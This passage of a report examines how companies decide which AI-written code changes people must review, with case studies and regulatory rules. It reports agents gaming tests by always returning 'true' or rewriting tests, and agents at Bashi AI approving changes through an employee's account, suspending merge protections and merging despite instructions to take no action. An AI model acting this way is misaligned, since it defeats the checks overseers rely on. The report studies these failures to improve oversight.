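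A company can act sensibly without settling this. It can let agents explain routine code while making sure that at least a few people understand the parts where a wrong explanation would be expensive, such as how refunds reach the accounts. Those people can share the knowledge between them.

### What might help

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) analysed reviewers' written answers about how their habits had changed since AI-written pull requests became common. In 62.5% of the answers, reviewers described deeper checks, such as running the code locally and testing business logic and edge cases. In 59.5%, they wanted certain conditions met before they would review a change, such as a human explanation of it or a named owner. Some refused to review broad rewrites in one pass. These answers are self-reported and don't show whether the new habits work.

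Running the software is the best-supported way to check AI-written code, provided the reviewer chooses what to run. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 35 of 40 checks aimed at a specific risk exposed a fault, while generic checks rarely did. Running the software helps less with things a person can't see by using it. In the case Ferris and Bonilla studied, for example, the operator couldn't see directly whether a backup was usable.

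The evidence for smaller changes is indirect. Balepur and colleagues found that students understood their code better when the agent had written fewer lines. Students who accepted the agent's edits one file at a time answered 78% of the questions correctly, against 62% for those who let edits through automatically. But the groups had only seven and six members, and the first group knew more to begin with. Splitting a change can also hide how the pieces fit together. A reviewer who sees only the payment half of the cents-and-euros change has no reason to object to it.

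Prediction means writing down what the code should do before looking at what it does. A reviewer who has written "total should be zero" will notice a total of €50. This addresses a weakness seen in five cases in the table above, where people produced evidence of a defect but failed to recognise it. Dissanayake and colleagues cite research from other fields showing that people relied too heavily on an AI's advice less often when they were made to think before accepting it. None of the code experiments tested prediction directly, but it takes only a minute or two and seems worth trying. It might also help with judgement calls, if the manager chose a refund rule before opening the agent's recommendation.

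Feedback on missed faults looks promising too. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed 28% of silent defects in the first half of the study and 51% in the second, after seeing which of their earlier solutions had failed. They checked about as often as before but chose better checks. Practice may explain some of the improvement. Their confidence did not become more accurate. A company could give similar feedback by planting an occasional harmless fault in a review queue and telling reviewers afterwards whether they caught it. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and flagging long runs of approvals, though they tested neither.

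Checking AI-written code depends on skilled reviewers, and companies may be training fewer of them. Wilmers and colleagues report that junior technical positions have become a smaller share of Anthropic's hiring, and that its hiring managers now put more weight on judgement and autonomy. People have traditionally developed that judgement by writing code and working out why it broke.

The evidence suggests that juniors learn less from reviewing an agent's code than from writing code themselves, though reviewing is a natural job to give them. Even the students who accepted edits file by file understood their code less well than the average student who had written it. It might be better for juniors to write some important code by hand, ask AI for explanations, and predict faults before a senior colleague reveals them. The more successful developers in Shen and Tamkin's trial used AI for explanations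 in this way. This approach would slow juniors down at first. Both experiments measured understanding on the day rather than over a career, so it is still unknown how much code a future reviewer needs to have written.

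## How organisations decide which changes a person must check

Skilled reviewers are scarce and miss many faults, so a company has to choose where to use them. Suppose agents and employees propose 200 changes a day, and a person needs 20 minutes to review each one. Reviewing them all would take about 67 hours a day, which is more than eight people working full time could do. If the company can spare only two full-time reviewers, about three in four changes will wait, be skimmed or be merged unread.

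Queues for review have already formed. In *Code review bottlenecks*, the chief technology officer of the software company Assembled reports that the median wait for a first review rose from 3.5 hours to more than 16 after its engineers adopted coding agents (Wang, 2026). *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* reports that the number of changes per developer at Meta rose by 51% in a year, while the typical size of a change roughly doubled (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026). Together, those figures imply about three times as much code per developer. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

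### When a review is worth its cost

As a simple rule, a human review pays for itself when p × d × L is greater than the cost of the review. p is the chance that a serious fault has survived the automated checks, d is the chance that the reviewer catches it, and L is the loss the company avoids by catching it. The table applies the rule to two invented changes, assuming that a reviewer's time costs $150 an hour.

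| | Documentation edit | Billing change |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious surviving fault (p) | 0.1% | 2% |
| Chance that the reviewer catches it (d) | 50% | 50% |
| Loss avoided (L) | $2,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected benefit of review | $1 | $1,000 |
| Cost of review | $50 for 20 minutes | $200 for 80 minutes |

On average, reviewing the documentation edit loses $49, while reviewing the billing change gains $800. If reviewers are short of time, the company should also compare the benefit per minute instead of reviewing changes in the order they arrive. That benefit is five cents for the documentation edit and $12.50 for the billing change.

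*Agentic Code Review* argues that how much review a change needs depends almost entirely on its "blast radius", meaning how much it could break. That covers most of the potential loss, but the reviewer's chance of catching the fault matters too, so choosing the right reviewer can matter as much as deciding to have one. For example, an engineer who has never seen the company's contract with a courier is unlikely to notice that a change breaches it, however expensive the breach would be.

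Fast rollback makes review less valuable because it lowers the likely loss, L. Suppose the billing change first goes to one customer in a hundred, and engineers can undo it within an hour. If that cuts the likely loss to $5,000, the expected benefit of review falls to $50, which is less than the $200 it costs. With these values of p and d, review breaks even at a loss of $20,000. But engineers roll back a change only when they notice a problem. A billing error of a few cents could go unnoticed for months, and rolling back the change would not recall invoices already sent.

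Companies have poor estimates of p, the chance that a change contains a serious fault, and d, the chance that a reviewer catches it. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, nine of 12 people caught one silent defect, but only one of 12 caught another. With those catch rates, reviewing the billing change would be worth $1,500 or about $167, depending on the kind of fault it contains. The value of p is uncertain because serious faults are rare and some are never discovered. The calculation also leaves out what reviewers learn about the system, and some approvals are compulsory regardless of the result. The calculation is more useful for ranking changes than for deciding close cases.

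### The Claude Code team's process

According to Wang, the Claude Code team runs several automated checks to lower p before anyone decides whether a person must check a change. It then releases changes gradually to lower L.

Before opening a pull request, Claude runs the tests, the build and a linter, which looks for common mistakes and poor style. A second agent reviews the diff. CI then runs tests across different platforms and checks that the program still builds and packages correctly, and any failure blocks the merge.

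The change then goes through an AI code review and a security review, which can also block the merge. InfoQ reports that the AI reviewer was spending most of its effort on existing code. That may turn up real bugs, but it does little to show whether the new change is safe.

A classifier then assigns the change a risk tier, which determines whether zero, one or two people must approve it. Changes to some files always need a person's approval, whatever the classifier's result. paddo lists billing, the automatic updater and the CI files, and notes that an agent's approval never counts as a person's. The choice of files fits the expected-loss rule because billing faults cost money directly, a broken updater could prevent users from receiving the repair, and a bad change to the CI files could weaken the checks on every later change.

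Approved changes enter a merge queue, which reruns the checks with each change applied to the latest version of the main code. This catches changes that work separately but fail together. For example, one agent might rename a function while another adds code that uses the old name. Both pull requests would pass their own tests, but without the queue, the second to merge would break the program.

After the merge, the new behaviour stays behind a feature flag while Anthropic's employees try it. The team then releases it to users on the "latest" channel and later to those on "stable". The author and the engineer on call watch for problems. They can turn off the flag, revert the change or merge a fix.

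To find out whether the process saves time, the team tracks how many human approvals and comments each pull request gets and how long it waits for a person. It also tracks reverts and incidents, because Wang counts time spent repairing bad code as part of the effort of review. Engineers would save no time by reading less code if they spent the same hours on repairs.

### Why the falling revert rate doesn't settle the question

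The team's revert rate fell by more than 40% between June and September 2026, but its merges more than doubled, so the number of reverts may not have fallen. For example, if a team went from 1,000 merges with a 2% revert rate to 2,000 merges with a 1.2% rate, its on-call engineers would have 24 changes to revert instead of 20.

The figures also can't isolate the effect of having people read less code. Anthropic released new models during 2026, and the team kept improving its AI reviewer, so agents may have written better code and caught more of their own mistakes. An increase in small, simple pull requests from agents would lower the revert rate even if risky changes were as dangerous as before. Agents also make it easier to fix a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one, and these fixes don't count as reverts. The September changes had been live for only a few weeks when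 Wang published the results in mid-October, so some faults may have appeared later.

The safest conclusion is that this team moved most of its code reading to machines without a visible rise in reverts. Reverts might have fallen further if people had read more. To find out, the team would have to pick comparable changes at random, require human review for half of them, and count later faults in each group. The trial would also show whether people catch faults that the team's AI reviewers miss, because those reviewers are all Claude and may share blind spots.

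### Letting low-risk changes skip review at Vercel

In *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, the web hosting company Vercel describes a repository that receives more than 400 pull requests a week. Each one used to need a person's approval and took an average of 29 hours to merge once it was ready for review. More than half of the approvals came without a comment, and 18% came within five minutes. Vercel's conclusion that mandatory review was "theater" goes too far, because a careful reviewer may have nothing to add to a good change, though five minutes is seldom enough to check much.

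Vercel had one of Google's Gemini models classify each pull request by its diff, title and description, for about five cents each. Changes to authentication, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure count as high-risk. Styling, documentation, tests, refactoring and features behind a switched-off flag count as low-risk. Whatever the model decides, a person must review any change that touches at least 100 files or a path with designated code owners.

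At first the labels had no effect, and Vercel's staff spent about three weeks comparing them with their own judgement and adjusting the instructions. Engineers could then see and dispute the labels. Finally, Vercel let low-risk changes merge without a reviewer, having decided in advance to stop doing so if the revert rate exceeded three times its usual 1.7%.

Vercel reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review and two of the 513 that people still reviewed. The groups weren't random, because engineers could ask for a review and may have done so for the riskier changes. There were also only two reverts, and if review made no difference, both would still be in the reviewed group about 19% of the time.

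None of the 671 changes was reverted, but the true revert rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. Suppose 0.6% of such changes contain a serious fault and a reviewer would catch half of those faults. A $50 review would then pay for itself only if the average fault cost more than about $17,000. Few styling mistakes are that expensive, so Vercel's decision looks sound for changes that really are low-risk.

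Recognising risky changes is the harder problem. Vercel's classifier marked 7% of data-integrity changes and 8% of security changes as low-risk, though some of those may have been harmless. The model also defaults to "low" if it finds no evidence of risk in the diff, which works only for risks visible in the code.

The time saved helped with high-risk changes. Reviewers checked just over five pull requests a week, down from 13, and the average wait for a first review of a large, high-risk change fell from 24.7 hours to 9. The share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%, perhaps partly because reviewers knew from the classifier's warnings what to look for. But the share of high-risk changes that people rubber-stamped barely changed, from 12.4% to 11.9%. The only rollback linked to an incident involved a change to how the site redirected visitors. The classifier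 had marked it as high-risk, and a person had reviewed and approved it.

### Risk scores and track records at Meta

Meta's system, RADAR, uses more information than the diff. It includes a statistical model that scores each change by how likely it is to cause an incident in production. Adams and colleagues give an example of a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. For the company with 200 changes a day, that would reduce review from 200 changes and 67 hours to 20 changes and less than seven hours. The 180 unreviewed changes would still include 40% of the harmful ones, so all 180 would need good automated checks and a fast rollback.

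To merge automatically, most changes need both a low score and an AI reviewer that is at least 80% confident that every part of the change is of a safe kind, such as removing unused code or adding a log message. Fixed rules exclude some code from automatic merging altogether.

Meta also considers where a change comes from. If a conventional program makes the same mechanical edit across thousands of files, engineers can approve the program once instead of checking each edit. Agents follow a prepared set of instructions, called a runbook, for each type of routine task. A runbook's changes can merge without human review only after 60 days with no incidents and few reverts, and Meta limits how many can merge per day. Each change must also rank in the safest half by risk score if its runbook has a strong record, or in the safest fifth if it doesn't.

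The limit for code submitted by employees is stricter. By default, only the safest 5% of their changes can go live without prior review, and in many cases a person still reviews the change afterwards. Reviewing later avoids delay and makes sense when a fault could do little harm in its first day, but not when a change sends money or deletes records.

By May 2026, Meta's RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 code changes and merged more than 331,000. Meta reverted the changes RADAR had reviewed at a third of the rate for other changes, and they caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. RADAR selects changes that are unlikely to cause trouble, so much of the gap would probably remain if a person read every one. The results are therefore weaker evidence for skipping human review than they appear, but they do show that Meta can separate routine changes from risky ones on a large scale.

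According to a footnote, experts examined all the incidents, and "none were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". This presumably means that a reviewer wouldn't have caught them, in which case d was close to zero for these faults. But the paper doesn't give the number of incidents, and it would be hard to conclude much from only a handful.

A company without Meta's data can partly check its risk classifier by sending a random sample of low-risk changes to a careful reviewer. If 150 of its 200 daily changes are low-risk, reviewing 5% of those 150 would take about two and a half hours a day. The reviewer would soon see whether the classifier was putting whole categories of change in the wrong tier. Measuring rare faults this way would be slow, though. If one low-risk change in a thousand had a serious fault, the sample would include one about every 130 working days, and the reviewer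 might miss it. Planting known faults in the review queue is a much faster way to estimate d.

### Code owners and written plans

Other companies require a person's approval for every change. Anthropic recommends this in its training material for large organisations, although its own Claude Code team is less strict. The merge gate should require a code owner's approval, not just a minimum number of approvals, because GitHub can count a bot's approval towards that number. Every file therefore needs a human owner. New edits should cancel earlier approvals, nobody should be able to bypass the rule, and agents must have no access to the owners' credentials.

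When Anthropic released its AI reviewer in March 2026, it said that approving changes was "still a human call", but by November it was testing an agent for approvals, as Osmani (2026) describes in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*. Each company sets the conditions for merging in its merge gate and, optionally, a policy file. The new tools partly protect those rules. Claude Code's "/ship" command normally commits a developer's unsaved work automatically, but it leaves the developer to commit changes to the files containing the agent's instructions, the review policy and the CI settings.

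Code ownership raises d by sending each change to somebody who knows that part of the system. But if owners must approve all 200 changes a day, they still need the same 67 hours, and many will approve changes in a few minutes, as Vercel's reviewers did. A company that isn't legally required to have every change approved could require owners' approval only for files where their knowledge matters, such as billing. Anthropic says its own engineering organisation works in a similar way, with people reviewing where domain expertise is important and Claude handling style, bugs and tests.

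Experts can also do more of their work before the agent writes any code. In Anthropic's training material, the AI reviewer checks every change for bugs, security flaws, and departures from the written specification and approved plan. The code owner then focuses on whether the change does what the plan intended and whether the risk is acceptable.

The material illustrates this with an invented insurer that wants to show customers the status of their claims. The data comes from an old claims system that can handle only 50 requests a second, so the plan is for the agent to store recent answers. The agent instead writes a status panel that requests the data every time the screen redraws. The AI reviewer catches this because it has read the plan. A person who saw only the diff would have no reason to object, and the code would probably work in a test with one customer.

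In this design, an expert supplies the limit of 50 requests once, and the AI reviewer applies it to each relevant change. This is a better use of an expert than relying on them to spot the problem in a diff. But if the expert omits the limit, neither the agent nor its reviewer will have it, and approving the plan will have achieved little.

No bank or insurer appears to have published results comparable to Vercel's or Meta's. Some banks require expertise at the start of the process. Goldman Sachs, for example, largely limits AI coding tools to technical staff. BNY has a more open policy and presumably relies more on later checks. Neither policy shows how many changes a person reads before release.

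Meta's results may not transfer to such companies. RADAR excludes any code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on financial reporting, and the Act probably covers a larger share of a bank's software than of Meta's. A bank's old systems may also lack the automated tests and gradual releases that make Meta's approach workable. A bank could still begin as Vercel did, by labelling changes for a few weeks without acting on the labels.

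### Teams that read no code

Two teams went further and made human code review optional or banned it. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) describes an OpenAI team that began with an empty repository in August 2025 and had its coding agent, Codex, write everything. Five months later, the product had about a million lines of code and hundreds of internal users. Three engineers, later seven, had merged about 1,500 pull requests, an average of 3.5 per engineer per day.

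Counting pull requests can badly understate the work of reviewing them. If each review took 20 minutes, an engineer could finish 3.5 a day in 70 minutes. But a million lines over 1,500 pull requests is an average of more than 650 lines each. At 400 lines an hour, reading 3.5 of them would take nearly six hours a day.

Engineers on the team may review a change but don't have to. Agents review one another's work and often merge it themselves, and few checks block a merge. The engineers choose priorities, turn users' feedback into acceptance criteria and check the results. They also write down architectural rules, such as which parts of the program may depend on which, and CI enforces them. When an agent gets stuck, the engineers ask what information or tool it lacked and have Codex add it to the repository.

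One team's project took a lot of skilled work, even though nobody wrote code. The team spent every Friday, a fifth of its week, cleaning up poor code. It then had agents search for known problems and propose repairs, most of which a person can check in under a minute.

Lopopolo justifies the light checks by saying "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". In the expected-loss rule, L was low because the product was an internal beta with a few outside testers. Lopopolo says the same approach would be irresponsible for a team that produced changes slowly, and doesn't know whether the architecture will stay coherent over several years. Five months is also too short to tell how hard the software will be to change once the original engineers leave.

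StrongDM sells software that controls access to companies' systems. According to McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, people on its AI team do not write or review any code. They define what the software should do, the situations it must handle and its constraints. AI agents then write and test the code until it meets those requirements.

The team found early on that ordinary tests were not enough, because an agent could pass a narrow test by writing a function that always returned "true", or rewrite the test to match faulty code. The team now describes complete user tasks, called scenarios, and often keeps them outside the repository so that the agent can't tailor the code to them. Another model estimates how often the software's behaviour would satisfy the user.

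Agents built imitations of outside services such as Slack, Jira and Google Drive so that the team could run these scenarios safely. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour against them, including failures that would be dangerous to cause in a live service. This solves only part of the integration problem, because the product could pass every scenario and still fail if the real Slack does something that its imitation doesn't.

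McCarthy suggests that teams spend at least $1,000 a day on AI for each engineer. At $150 an hour, that would pay for nearly seven hours of human review. This approach therefore saves people's time but not necessarily money, although prices may have changed since February 2026.

McCarthy gives no rates of defects, incidents or security flaws, so the account shows that a team can work this way but not how safe the result is. The missing data matters more for StrongDM than for OpenAI's internal tool, because a fault in access software could let an intruder into a customer's systems. Scenarios can replace a reviewer's search for faults, but they can't be held responsible by a customer. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that the approach upsets the usual way of assigning responsibility for what software does.

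### What open-source projects do

Human review of agents' code has become more common in public projects. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) tracked pull requests in 2,860 public GitHub repositories to which both agents and people contributed. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the rate for people's pull requests, which had stayed at about 14%.

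This may seem to conflict with the finding by Yu and colleagues that reviewers, as they gained experience, approved more of agents' work. The findings could both be true if projects reviewed more of the agents' changes but individual reviewers became less demanding. The data cover only public repositories and end before most of the company results described above, so they don't show whether companies were reading more or less of their agents' code by late 2026.

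Projects seem to have chosen which of the AI agents' changes to review. Projects that merged some pull requests without review did so for 69% of agents' changes to tests, 41% of their refactorings and 25% of their bug fixes. For people's pull requests, the rates varied only from 8% to 14% across types of change.

The high figure for tests is worrying if a project relies on those tests instead of reading the code. Adding a test rarely does harm, but an agent that deletes or weakens one can hide a fault from every later check. Vercel's classifier puts tests in the low-risk group. Meta counts new tests as safe but doesn't let runbooks with "test" in their names merge changes automatically, because it wants people to oversee the testing system itself. A good set of risk tiers would distinguish between adding a test and changing an existing one.

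Agarwal and colleagues also found that conclusions about oversight depend on who counts as a reviewer. The table shows who took part in reviewing merged pull requests, averaged across projects over the whole period. This average gives each project equal weight and includes the early months, so the shares with no review are higher than the 12% and 14% above.

| People involved in the review | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
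|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the developer who ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The share of agents' pull requests that had independent review depends on who counts as the author. It was 65.5% if the agent is the author, because the developer who ran it then counts as an independent reviewer, and 25.4% if the agent is only a tool and that developer is the author. The share for people's pull requests was 48.0%.

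Whether the developer who requested a change can also check it depends on the fault. A developer who had an AI tool write the code can notice that it crashes or ignores part of the request. But if they forgot to say what should happen when a customer returns a discounted item, they will probably overlook the same gap when they review the result. The Claude Code team aims for at most one person per change, and that person can be the author, so a change can meet this goal without anyone else questioning the request.

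## Accountability: who approved a change, and what auditors and regulators require

If the shop's AI reviewer found more faults in refund code than any of its engineers did, the shop could sensibly stop asking engineers to look for them. It would still need somebody to decide whether new refund code can go live, because a mistake would cost the shop and its customers money. The shop can't sue or discipline an AI reviewer, and the reviewer has no money to pay compensation. A person has to have the authority to accept the risk, and somebody has to answer to customers, auditors or a court if the code fails.

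### What an approval can mean

Examining a change means reading or testing it. Having authority over it means the company lets you accept its risks, and being responsible for it means you must explain the result and face the consequences. An approval on a pull request can suggest all three, but they often belong to different people. At a shop, for example, a junior engineer may carefully test a change to the refund code without having the authority to risk £500,000 on it, while the finance director may have that authority but never open the diff. The shop is responsible to its customers even if nobody looked at the code.

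With AI agents, companies also have to ask who carried out the approval. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) therefore distinguishes between the authority for an action, its execution, the identity recorded for it, the verification of the work, and the consequences. GitHub records which account approved which version and when, but not whether the account's owner examined the code or even knew about the approval.

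Separation of duties means that whoever makes a change may not be the only one to approve it. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) explains that this helps to catch errors and makes fraud harder, since two people would have to collude to hide it. An AI reviewer can help catch errors, but it doesn't protect against fraud if the same person controls both the reviewer and the agent that writes the code. An engineer who wanted to send refunds to their own bank account could have one agent write the code and the other approve it, without having to persuade a colleague. An AI reviewer would be an obstacle if the engineer couldn't instruct or reconfigure it, but then somebody else would have to control it.

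### The Bashi AI case

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes what happened to this rule at Bashi AI, a London startup whose software helps credit funds analyse borrowers' finances. Prospective clients had asked how the firm protected their confidential documents, so it was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an outside auditor examines a company's controls over customers' data. Manji, the technical lead, worked with two other engineers.

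Manji ran many Claude Code sessions at once, mostly through Manji's own GitHub account. One session reviewed colleagues' pull requests and submitted approvals, and another merged changes. No agent had its own account. The merge gate required a passing test run and an approval from an account other than the author's.

Between 21 July and 16 October 2026, the firm merged 786 pull requests, and Manji associates 657 of them with agents. Of these, 229 carried an explicit sign of an agent's work. The other 428 came from Manji's account with no such sign. Session logs survived for 342 of those 428, and they showed that an agent had opened 330.

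From 3 October, the firm enforced the rule without interruption. Excluding routine bot updates, it merged 263 pull requests into the main branch in that period. Every one had an approval from a second account and a passing test run, both for the exact version merged. But for 71 of them (27%), the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. In 57 of those 71, the change itself also showed signs of an agent's work, although GitHub showed one person checking another's code. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 had reached production.

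The table shows what Manji could establish about a change that an agent had approved and merged through the lead's account.

| Question | What the records show | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Who prepared the change? | The account that opened it, and sometimes a sign of an agent | How much of it an agent wrote |
| Who reviewed it? | An agent's review, in the saved session logs | What any person read |
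| Who decided to accept it? | Nothing | Whether Manji or an agent decided |
| Who submitted the approval? | Manji's account, and the session that used it | Nothing |
| Who merged it? | Manji's account, and usually the session or script | On whose instruction |

Some of these 71 approvals passed on a decision that Manji had made, while others left the decision to the agent. Manji kept no record of which were which, so nobody can now show that a person made any of the decisions. The other 192 merges had an approval from an engineer's account, but it is also uncertain whether a person decided on those, because Manji had no logs from the engineers' computers and one engineer also used agents to review code.

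The rule had lapsed several times before October. In the first ten weeks, when administrators could merge without an approval, only 103 of 391 merges met both conditions. The team began working under the rule on 28 September, but 18 of the next 59 merges still did not meet both conditions, mostly because scripts turned enforcement off for individual merges during an emergency security repair. One script also misread the test results and recorded four merges as passing when they had not. According to the logs, agents made every change to the protection settings that Manji could trace, and the account that let them approve changes also let them suspend the rule.

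Instructions did little to prevent this. In August, an agent told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests. On 14 October, another merged seven linked pull requests in 58 seconds. Six of them had out-of-date approvals and tests that hadn't started. This broke no rule, because the changes went into working branches that the merge gate didn't cover, and the combined change needed a fresh approval and a passing test before it reached the main branch. But an auditor reading the history would see seven merges by the technical lead.

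Manji also asked the two engineers when their reviews had mattered. The first said that useful reviews "tested the claim against real domain data", while other reviews only confirmed what CI had already shown. One test that had passed in CI failed three of the five times this engineer ran it. The second engineer found review useful for trying things outside the diff, such as boundary values, but of little use for reading the diff "like a model would". Their answers fit the experiments in which checks aimed at a specific risk exposed most faults. The first engineer let agents do the line-by-line reading, then checked their findings and decided whether to approve. The approval is a real human decision, though the engineer may miss whatever the agents miss.

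One engineer approved two changes on the condition that somebody first fixed a misleading figure. GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix. A reviewer who wants something fixed before a merge should request changes and approve only after the author has made them.

The study covers one small firm, and its technical lead directed the agents, managed the engineers who answered the questions, and wrote the study with AI's help. The enforced period lasted only two weeks, and no auditor has assessed the evidence. Still, the main finding is easier to believe because it is embarrassing for the person who reported it. Any company whose agents use employees' accounts could have the same problem without knowing it.

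### Making approvals traceable to people

Manji mainly proposes giving agents their own identities, so that GitHub records their actions separately. This isn't enough alone, because a GitHub account with permission to open pull requests can also submit reviews. Manji would therefore also require approval from a human code owner whose credentials agents can't use, a safeguard Anthropic recommends to large organisations. Agents could still write code, comment and merge approved changes, but only people could change the merge gate's settings. The log isn't independent evidence of approval if an agent can write "Manji approved this" in it.

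Three days after the study ended, Bashi had not yet separated the accounts but planned to do so before the audit. Manji also intends to tell the auditor which approvals agents submitted. EY's survey of more than 2,000 auditors' reports gives another reason to sort out accounts early, since 40% of the deviations in SOC 2 reports concerned access to systems. EY's advice includes reducing the number of shared accounts.

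GitHub's Copilot cloud agent "cannot approve or merge a pull request" that it wrote, according to GitHub documentation quoted in *Where Accountability Lives*. Manji adds that approval from the person who requested the work doesn't count towards the required number of approvals. But since September 2026, GitHub's separate AI reviewer has been able to submit approvals that count.

### What auditors and industry standards require

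SOC 2 is voluntary, although many business customers insist on it. Under its criterion for changes, CC8.1, a company is expected to authorise, test, approve and implement them in a controlled way. As Manji points out, the criterion does not prescribe review by two people. Bashi chose two-person review as its own control and offered it as evidence. A company that tells its auditor that a second engineer approves every change could therefore fail to meet its own description if it skips that approval, even if the criterion would have allowed another arrangement.

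The payment card standard, PCI DSS, is more specific. It requires companies to review their own software for vulnerabilities before release, using manual review, automated review or both. A manual review, unlike an automated one, must be done by someone who knows about secure coding and didn't write the code, and a manager who is neither the author nor the reviewer must approve the result. A manual review therefore involves at least three people.

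PCI DSS allows a machine to review code, but approving a release is a separate step. Every change to a production system needs documented approval from "authorized parties", whom the accompanying guidance describes as individuals with the authority and knowledge to understand the change's impact. It would be hard to argue that an agent using an employee's account is such an individual. Roles in development and production must also be separate, though small teams can use other procedures that keep people accountable.

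Aviation standards place more emphasis on who does the checking. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires many checks on the most critical code to be done by someone other than the developer, or by a tool. If nobody verifies the tool's output, the developer generally has to qualify the tool, which means showing that it is dependable for that use. This is hard to show for a language model, because its answers can vary from one run to the next. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration's non-binding guidance, *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), recommends review by people who did not work on the design, particularly when the risk is high.

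Financial rules focus on process. In the EU, the technical standards under the Digital Operational Resilience Act require financial firms to keep the functions that approve changes independent of those that request and implement them. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires managers to assess their controls over financial reporting but doesn't prescribe code review. India's central bank requires a defined change-management and security review process for all application changes, according to CyberNX, a security company.

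| Rule | Must a person examine the code? | Must the check or approval be independent? |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, CC8.1 | No | The company chooses its controls and proves that it follows them |
| PCI DSS, code review | No | Yes, if people do the review |
| PCI DSS, release | No, but an authorised party must approve | Yes, through separate roles or an equivalent procedure |
| DO-178C | Not if a suitable tool does the check | Yes, for many checks on critical software |
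| FDA guidance | Not for every change | Recommended where possible |
| EU financial rules | Not specified for each change | Yes, for approving changes |

These rules are a weak argument for making somebody read every diff, and a much stronger one for keeping people's and agents' accounts apart.

In February 2026, COSO, whose framework many companies use for their financial controls, published guidance on generative AI. According to EY's summary, companies need evidence of how AI shaped a judgement as well as validation of the final output. *Can AI agents change infrastructure and stay compliant*, published in 2026 by Scalr, which sells infrastructure tools, lists four requests that recur in practitioners' guidance, including a unique identity for each agent and a human approver who isn't the author. These requests leave open whether an agent's approval can ever count. Until auditors settle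 that, a company would be wise to assume that an agent's approval can't replace a human approval it has promised, and to treat the employee who directed an agent as the author of the agent's code.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act, often cited as a reason to keep a person involved, requires human oversight only for high-risk AI systems (European Commission, *Article 14*). Makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it.

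An AI system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, such as a car or a toy, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because of the area in which it is used. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high-risk AI systems* lists these areas, which include critical infrastructure, employment, essential services and law enforcement. Software development isn't among them, so an ordinary coding agent falls outside Article 14. A July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), clarifies that systems used solely for non-safety aspects of automation or convenience are not safety components, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

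A coding agent's intended purpose can change whether it counts as high-risk. A company that turned its agent into a tool for rating engineers' performance could bring it under the employment rules. Human involvement "has no effect" on the classification, according to the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026).

If an AI agent writes a program that sorts job applications, the program is probably high-risk under the EU AI Act, so the recruiter who uses it must be able to disregard its recommendations. Article 14 doesn't require an engineer to read the code, although other parts of the Act impose duties on the program's maker. The article explicitly requires two people to confirm a result, but only for certain systems that identify people remotely from their biometric data.

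The high-risk requirements don't apply yet. The amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Companies that use coding agents already have a lighter duty to take measures that support their staff's understanding of AI. The amended text doesn't require any specific level of knowledge.

The Cyber Resilience Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), will matter more to most companies that sell software. It makes manufacturers responsible for the security of products with digital elements, whether a person or an agent wrote the code. Products must have a level of security appropriate to their risks, a secure default configuration and no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on sale. Manufacturers must also exercise due diligence on any open-source components they use, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin.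 These requirements do not call for a person to approve each change.

Most of the EU Cyber Resilience Act applies from 11 December 2027, but reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 (Orrick, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident (TechInformed, *Manufacturers face 24-hour EU cyber reporting deadline from September*, 2026). This deadline leaves them little time to work out what unfamiliar agent-written code does.

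An update can also create new obligations if it is a "substantial" modification, meaning that it affects compliance with the security requirements or changes the product's purpose to one the original risk assessment didn't cover. An agent could make 40 small changes that each look routine but together turn a photo app into one that handles medical images. Somebody has to follow the product as a whole, because no single diff would show this.

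The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a person injured by defective software can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. Careful review may help a company avoid defects, but a reviewer's approval is not a general defence once a defect has caused harm.

### When the approver only takes the blame

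Critics object that compulsory approval can give a company someone to blame without giving anyone control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they could barely influence, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Suppose the shop names one engineer to approve 60 changes a day. Even if the engineer does nothing else in an eight-hour day, that leaves eight minutes for each change. If the shop disciplines the engineer for missing a refund fault, it punishes them for failing at an impossible job, while the manager who set the workload goes unquestioned.

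This objection seems right about many existing approvals, since skilled people often miss subtle faults and quickly get used to saying yes. Responsibility should therefore go to whoever had the power to prevent the harm, rather than to nobody. In this example, that is mainly the manager.

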